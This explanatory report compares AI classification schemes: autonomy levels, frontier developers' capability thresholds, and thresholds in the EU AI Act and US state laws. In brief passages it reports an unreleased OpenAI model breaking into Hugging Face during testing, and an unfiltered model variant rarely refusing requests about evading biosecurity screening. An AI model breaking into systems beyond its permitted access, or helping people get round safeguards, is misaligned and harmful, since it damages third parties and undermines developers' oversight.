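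A model tested in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) had similar difficulty sorting written scenarios into the Act's classes. It identified 88 per cent of the high-risk scenarios, and 82 per cent of those it labelled high-risk were correct. It had much more trouble telling the two lowest classes apart, because the Act describes what is banned or high-risk in detail but gives little detail about the rest. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with examples of high-risk systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured yet whether the guidelines make readers agree more often.

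### Levels of AI autonomy and capability

Researchers who test agreement usually report a coefficient, such as kappa or alpha, that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The nearest test for AI autonomy is *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), in which three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for AI agents, and scored each on several attributes. Their overall kappa was 0.64. They agreed fairly well on how the agents were organised (0.67) and on the human's part in the process (0.65), but poorly on what actions the software could take (0.30), which is probably the attribute a regulator would care about most. Ten applications are too few to estimate these figures precisely.

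Other studies report how well raters agreed, but the raters weren't assigning AI systems to classes. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks by how far current AI could automate them and how much human involvement they would need, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.51. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.93 for raters who used a five-level autonomy scale to code software developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated how demanding test questions were for an AI model, using scales that could help to measure capability.

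There seems to be no published study in which independent raters, such as a developer's staff and a regulator's, place the same AI systems on a published autonomy or capability scale. The SAE levels seem to lack such a study too, even though American law has relied on them for years. One would be cheap to run, since twenty engineers and officials could each read the manuals and design documents for thirty vehicle features and assign each feature a level.

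### Misread schemes still become law

None of these results shows that misreading keeps a scheme from becoming law. The survey by Seppelt and colleagues dates from 2018, and NHTSA still attached reporting duties to the SAE levels in 2021. The appliedAI team could not place 40 per cent of its systems in 2023, but the AI Act came into force the next year with its risk classes. To test whether misreading makes legal failure more likely, researchers would have to measure agreement on many schemes before any legislature had chosen between them, and nobody has done so.

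The effect of a mistake also depends on who makes it. Most of the duties attached to the SAE levels fall on companies, and a driver's confusion does not stop a maker from filing a crash report. That confusion matters much more under a law like Germany's, which requires the driver to stay ready to take over. Legislators can also accept that readers will disagree and decide whose answer counts, usually the maker's in American vehicle law and the transport secretary's in Britain.

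## AI developers' capability thresholds and autonomy scales

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own capability classes, test their own models and decide which class each model has reached. A carmaker also chooses the level of its own product, but a committee wrote the SAE levels it chooses from. AI developers publish their classes and procedures in safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when the evaluation group METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

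Most of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, each describing an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes these as "if-then" commitments. The company writes down the danger and its response in advance, which should leave it less room to change its mind when a valuable product is at stake.

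### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no real catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined. It used the ASL label both for a class of models and for the safeguards that class needed.

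According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company redefined an AI Safety Level (ASL) in October 2024 as a set of technical and operational safeguards and put the dangerous abilities in a separate list. Instead of assigning each model a level, the policy now required a particular set of safeguards for each ability that crossed a threshold. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often, and required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. By then it had found its own rules hard to follow exactly. Its lapses included finishing a round of tests three days late and replacing test tasks when the policy arguably required an amendment first (Anthropic, 2026).

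In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one. It wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might know enough biology to need stricter safeguards and still be a poor substitute for a research engineer, and a single number could not convey both facts. The Defense Science Board had made much the same criticism of levels of autonomy for drones.

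Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, though it had not established that it had. In the same month, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people whom ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This may well be right, but Anthropic was changing a standard that it had to meet itself.

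Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that earlier versions specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, and version 3 only for the next one. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It moved a stricter security standard, meant to stop theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

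Anthropic still uses the term AI Safety Level (ASL), but only for safeguards that it maintains now. ASL-3 consists of filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft. There is no ASL-4 for a model to reach. For future abilities, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk.

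Competition was part of the reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Measurement was also a problem, because pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than the company expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that a stronger model is available before the results are.

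Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher class, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. This problem resembles the level 2 loophole in traffic law. They regret the loss of the pause commitment, since a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

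Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### OpenAI's High and Critical, and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* keeps only High and Critical, and applies them separately to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For a Critical capability, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

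Astra was the first model to reach the top class. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. The company had also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, and the monitoring took about 20 per cent more computing.

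OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public on 17 November. A Critical rating therefore requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when they are strong enough.

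These classes may not last. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems it was building. The November release still relied on the old classes, and its safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has separate sets of tests for High and Critical abilities in biology.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, which broadly means a model acting against its developers' intentions. Each level applies to one kind of danger, so a model as a whole has no level. The number in a name such as "CBRN uplift level 1" counts thresholds within one domain, in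 this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN).

### Help with biological weapons under three frameworks

All three developers have a threshold for help with biological weapons, and each words it differently. The table gives the lowest one in each framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
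| What it lets them do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | No stated baseline | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Suppose a model helps a science graduate produce a known agent, but not use it in a way that could hurt many people. OpenAI would probably classify the model as High, because its wording requires only that novices can create the threat. The model might not cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires that novices can also use the weapon and that the damage could be catastrophic. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much the expected harm rises in its reference scenarios, and careful analysts could easily disagree about that estimate.

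The amount of help required is also vague. If one in 1,000 graduates who tried would succeed with the tools of 2021, and the model raised this to five in 1,000, five times as many would succeed but 995 would still fail. OpenAI requires "meaningful" assistance, which doesn't specify whether such an increase qualifies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that High could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

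The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic reworded its threshold in May 2026, and it now concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical class covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that, connected to laboratory equipment, completes all the work on a regulated or novel agent without human help. A model that could make a regulated but familiar agent by itself would be Critical for OpenAI, but the agent would not meet Anthropic's definition of novel. Google DeepMind has no second threshold for these weapons in version 3.0 of its framework.

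The developers' tests also have similar aims but different methods. OpenAI publishes the names of its tests, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several on troubleshooting laboratory work and predicting how proteins behave. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's policy names no tests, because the company doesn't think it can specify them in advance.

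Outside organisations sometimes test the models as well. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran for OpenAI between 26 October and 13 November. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological ability. But with the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding concerned a second line of defence. OpenAI responded at least four days before release with a variant that refused every request, though no class boundary was involved.

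Crossing a threshold has roughly the same result at each developer. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections for the lower threshold and extends them to more kinds of request for the higher one. OpenAI holds back a model until it judges the risks small enough. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases the model. Their frameworks don't require them to get permission from an outside authority, whereas the maker of a self-driving car in Britain must do so.

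### When the company meets the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how far its classification has moved away from sorting models into classes. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

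Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with a baseline year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when one year brings that much. An 18-fold gain would fall well short, and a company can double its researchers' output without coming near an 81-fold gain.

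Anthropic has had to revise the definition repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 ruled out that interpretation. Version 3.4 added that AI does not meet the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

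The threshold was also difficult to apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at below a factor of two in its August 2026 risk report. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers concerned at both organisations leaned against that view. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the threshold now covers the company's pace of research as well as the ability of any one model.

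Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports that outsiders review. The company also planned to get better at breaking its own filters than participants in its public reward scheme. It met a version of that goal for its biological-weapons filters on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), but it judged the result itself.

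The threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic has promised to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3 of the policy had always allowed this, and Anthropic had made that clearer in its April revision.

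Anthropic made the November declaration in a filing for its planned sale of shares. US securities law can make a company liable for materially false statements in such a document, so the threshold has a small legal effect that was probably unintended. The law does not require Anthropic to adopt the safeguards that the policy attaches to the threshold, but the company could be liable for misleading investors about whether the threshold has been reached.

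### What twelve policies have in common

METR's comparison is the broadest evidence on whether the frameworks are growing together. It counts how many of the twelve policies contain each element.

| Element | Policies |
|---|---|
| Limits on how people can use a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
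| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |

The policies also overlap in the dangers they cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven of the twelve as covering biological or chemical weapons, eleven as covering cyberattacks or malicious software, and six as covering AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies are listed as covering large-scale manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, identified a similar core in its 2025 report on risk taxonomies and thresholds, made up of weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Both organisations have ties to what they describe, since METR, which published *Common Elements*, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the Forum was describing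 its own members.

Some of this agreement has since weakened. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment. Version 3 dropped cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyber ability, for which Anthropic now has no threshold.

AI developers have not converged on names for capability levels. Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds, Meta has moderate, high and critical risk thresholds, and Microsoft rates abilities as low, medium, high or critical. Even when developers use the same word, it can mean different things. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it much easier for someone with little skill to develop a known weapon, while OpenAI rates help to novices with known threats as only High. The German and American driving scales likewise used "high automation"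 for different levels.

Magic, which builds coding models, and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most of the other developers describe abilities in words and judge case by case. A benchmark score is much easier to check than a judgment, but it may measure the wrong thing. Magic's policy, for instance, called for full testing for dangerous abilities once a model scored 50 per cent on a public coding test.

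Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks that adopted Anthropic's structure, in which a described ability triggers a safeguard, but not its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). People rarely have to interpret one AI developer's thresholds in another's contract, so shared labels have offered little benefit, and each company has been free to word its thresholds around its own products and tests.

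No statute uses ASLs, High and Critical, or Critical Capability Levels as its own classes, though California and others now require large developers to publish a framework of their choosing. Anthropic handles such duties in a separate compliance document and deliberately keeps the statutory definition of catastrophic risk out of its main policy. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes cyberattacks and weapons among its "systemic risk" categories. Separate documents let a company revise its voluntary classes without automatically changing what it has told a regulator, and they make those classes less likely to become law by accident.

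### Levels of AGI and the OECD's indicators

Other scales describe what AI can do but don't call for any response. In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term AGI has no agreed definition. They cited the driving levels as a model of how a shared scale can help people discuss policy and progress.

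| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. Morris and her colleagues put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5 among narrow systems, and the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 among general ones. A general system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, so its rating depends on which tasks the rater lists and whom the rater counts as skilled. The scale did not include tests to settle either question.

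Researchers and journalists use the levels to discuss progress, but Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to Critical Capability Levels instead. AGI has been a legal trigger in at least one contract. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had. The companies' announcement did not mention the levels. A panel can decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI without them, much as a jury decides whether a driver took reasonable care.

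The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took a different approach in its AI Capability Indicators of June 2025, which have a five-level scale for each of nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction and vision. More than 50 experts worked on the project, which placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are now about two years old and may be out of date.

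The OECD's indicators give an AI system nine separate ratings, so its strengths and weaknesses don't have to be averaged. The four-stage model of automation did the same in aviation. The OECD meant the indicators for education and labour ministries that want to know which human skills AI can match. It has good access to rule-makers, and the EU's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, but no law seems to impose a duty at any level of the indicators. Ministries can use them to plan school courses without such a law.

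### Levels of autonomy for agents

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps using tools. An agent that arranges business trips, for example, might use a web browser and a company's payment system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, proposes five levels for agents. Like SAE's levels, they are based on the person's role.

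| Level | User's role | Arranging a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She chooses everything, and the agent fills in forms when told |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share the work, and she can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the trip and asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work but asks before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and she can only watch or stop it |

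*Levels of AGI* has its own autonomy scale, which is easy to confuse with Feng and colleagues' scale. In *Levels of AGI*, "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI, which gives advice when a person asks. In Feng and colleagues' scale, it is level 3 and refers to the person, whom the AI consults. In a purchasing contract, "consultant-level agent" could mean either.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can move the travel agent from level 4 to level 5 by removing one confirmation step, without making the software more capable. The level is therefore easier to change than an SAE level, since different SAE levels usually come with different sensors and backup systems. It is also weak evidence of danger, because an unreliable agent can be at level 5 as easily as a reliable one.

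They therefore suggest a test that connects the two, in which an evaluator would find the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a required success rate. Suppose that rate is 90 per cent, and the travel agent reaches 70 per cent alone, 85 per cent when somebody approves its payments and 94 per cent when it also asks about preferences. It would qualify for level 3 and no higher. An independent body would record that limit in an "autonomy certificate" for a particular set of tools and a particular setting. Giving the agent access to the company's bank account could require a new certificate.

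Such a certificate would be binding if a law required it, or if an insurer or online marketplace refused to deal with agents that lacked one. Someone other than the developer would also judge the agent's level, which neither J3016 nor the AI companies' frameworks provide for. No public authority seems to issue such certificates yet, and developers who describe their agents by level assign the level themselves, as carmakers first did.

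## Which AI classifications statutes have adopted

AI laws mainly classify by what a system is for, how much computation went into training a model and how much revenue its developer earns. They don't seem to use developers' own capability levels or an autonomy scale for agents. They mostly leave developers to decide which abilities are dangerous, then hold them to those decisions.

### The EU's classes by use

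The risk classes in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping camera footage to build face-recognition databases. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside inspection. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and border control. A company that uses a language model to rank job applicants therefore has a high-risk system, but the same model writing the company newsletter would not be high-risk, and neither would a far more capable one.

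Under the EU AI Act, the provider first decides whether a system on the Annex III list is high-risk. The provider can keep the system out of that class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts applications into a standard format. The provider can't do this if the system profiles people.

The EU amended the Act and postponed its heaviest duties. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The first high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

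| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
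| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's research service reports that the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first such standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Legislators had finished the classes two years earlier, but companies still lacked detailed instructions for meeting the duties attached to each class.

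### A capability class with a shortcut

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the classes above don't fit it. While the Act was still a draft, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter for such models, with a stricter class for models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This class is defined by capability and has only one threshold, which rises automatically as the most advanced models improve, so a model that matched the best in 2024 may be ordinary by 2028.

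Few officials could apply that definition to a new model without months of testing. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

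CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's 2026 comparison of nine American, European and industry schemes, notes that this power could apply to a model like DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese model reportedly cost about $6 million to train, although the total cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. A fixed threshold would miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities, but the Commission can examine a model's abilities directly.

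Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting it against theft and attack. The Act describes these duties only broadly. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how to meet them in more detail for companies that choose to sign it.

The Code requires each signatory to define its own systemic-risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then sets out which safeguards each tier needs and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

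Two signatories can therefore have quite different tiers and tier names. The rule about an unreached tier could still affect a company's scale. Critical is the highest class on OpenAI's scale, and Astra has reached it for cybersecurity, so a document that follows the Code would need a tier above Critical.

Developers can use the Code to show compliance, much as aircraft software developers use DO-178C, but its legal position is weaker. A harmonised standard would give developers a presumption of compliance, which the Code does not. According to the Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

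### One definition in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its coverage depends on training compute and revenue, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

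The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other training after the first run, but the law counts only the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that slightly adapts someone else's very large model is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

Two more figures determine which dangers a large developer must manage. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, so a cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment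 and cut the victim's market value by $5 billion would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four figures. New York's law originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough, and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which align the act with California's.

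| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

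States differ more in the duties they attach to the classes than in the classes themselves. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services every two years and to share the cost of running the scheme. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result.

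### Where 10^26 came from

The American compute threshold is older than these laws. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the federal government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including their training plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was provisional, and the Department of Commerce was supposed to work out a better definition. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

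President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never replaced the order's placeholder figure. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had already combined that figure with a training cost of $100 million. California then enacted SB 53, which repeated the order's wording, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and New York and Illinois enacted laws with the same words.

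EU negotiators were drafting their chapter on general-purpose models when the order came out. CSIS describes the order's threshold as a benchmark for them, but they set their own threshold ten times lower.

In May 2026 CSIS counted the models in a public database run by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing went into well-known models. Only three were above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and about 15 were between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold therefore covered about 18 of these models, and the American threshold covered three.

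The true American number is probably higher. Most leading developers don't publish their training computation, so the database can include only models whose computation someone has estimated. CSIS inferred that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic, which had no model among the three, had already published a document to comply with the law, suggesting that it regards itself as a frontier developer.

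### Answering for one's own tiers

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose such a risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't specify how many there should be, what abilities they should describe or which safeguards should follow. But if a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

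A company's private classification thus becomes binding on that company alone. Suppose a developer's framework puts a model in tier 2 if it can help a novice make a nerve agent, and requires a filter on chemistry questions before the developer releases any tier 2 model. The developer would break the law if it released such a model without the filter. A competitor whose framework had no tier 2 could legally release an equally capable model without a filter, as long as it followed its own procedures.

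This approach goes further than self-classification under SAE's levels, because an AI developer in California both writes and applies the classes. It can also change them, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 gives the regulated company some power over what the law requires, much as a statute that refers to the current edition of J3016 gives some to a private committee.

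Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and similar rules. The framework has its own tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction, and for AI sabotage and loss of control. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

Anthropic had good reason to keep its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework. If they had been the same document, each lapse it has admitted under the policy could have led to a penalty. Version 3 of the voluntary policy no longer lists cyber operations, but the SB 53 framework still has to address them because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks.

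SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, even outside the compliance framework. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The weakness of the device is that it punishes companies for breaking promises but not for promising little. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to keep its binding framework short and general. Publication counters this to some extent, since journalists, customers and competitors can compare the frameworks. Anthropic defends the law on the ground that companies can no longer quietly abandon such commitments. It supported the bill and already followed similar practices, so it had less to lose than a developer starting from nothing.

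### Three developers under two laws

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each release a new general-purpose model in Europe and California in December 2026. The EU can fine a developer of such a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3×10^25 | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 |
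| Revenue last year | $2 billion | $100 million | $5 billion |
| EU class | Systemic risk (presumed) | Systemic risk (presumed) | Systemic risk (presumed) |
| Highest EU fine | $60 million | €15 million | $150 million |
| California class | None | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| Must publish and follow a framework in California | No | No | Yes |
| Highest SB 53 penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation |

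In Europe all three companies are in the same class and have the same four extra duties. Alder's model is the closest to the threshold, so Alder has the best chance of arguing that its model is an exception, but it would need evidence about what the model can do.

Alder has no duties under California's SB 53, although it earns 20 times as much as Birch. That would change if it trained the same model with another 8×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The total would reach 1.1×10^26, above the law's computation threshold, and Alder would enter the top class immediately because its revenue is already high enough. If Alder instead quadrupled its training computation every year, it would cross the threshold in about ten months.

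Birch must publish a short transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff whom the law protects as whistleblowers. But SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so if Birch never published its report, the Attorney General would have to rely on some other law. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. If Birch's revenue passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in 2028.

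Cedar has all of Birch's duties and must also publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. It must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. A $1 million penalty would be 0.02 per cent of its revenue. The maximum EU fine is 150 times as large, so Cedar's lawyers would probably worry more about the EU's law, even though California's holds Cedar to more specific promises.

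The revenue test spares Birch the cost of a full compliance programme, even though its model could be as dangerous as Cedar's. The legislature intended this. SB 53's findings state that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be needed then.

### Congress, Korea and Japan

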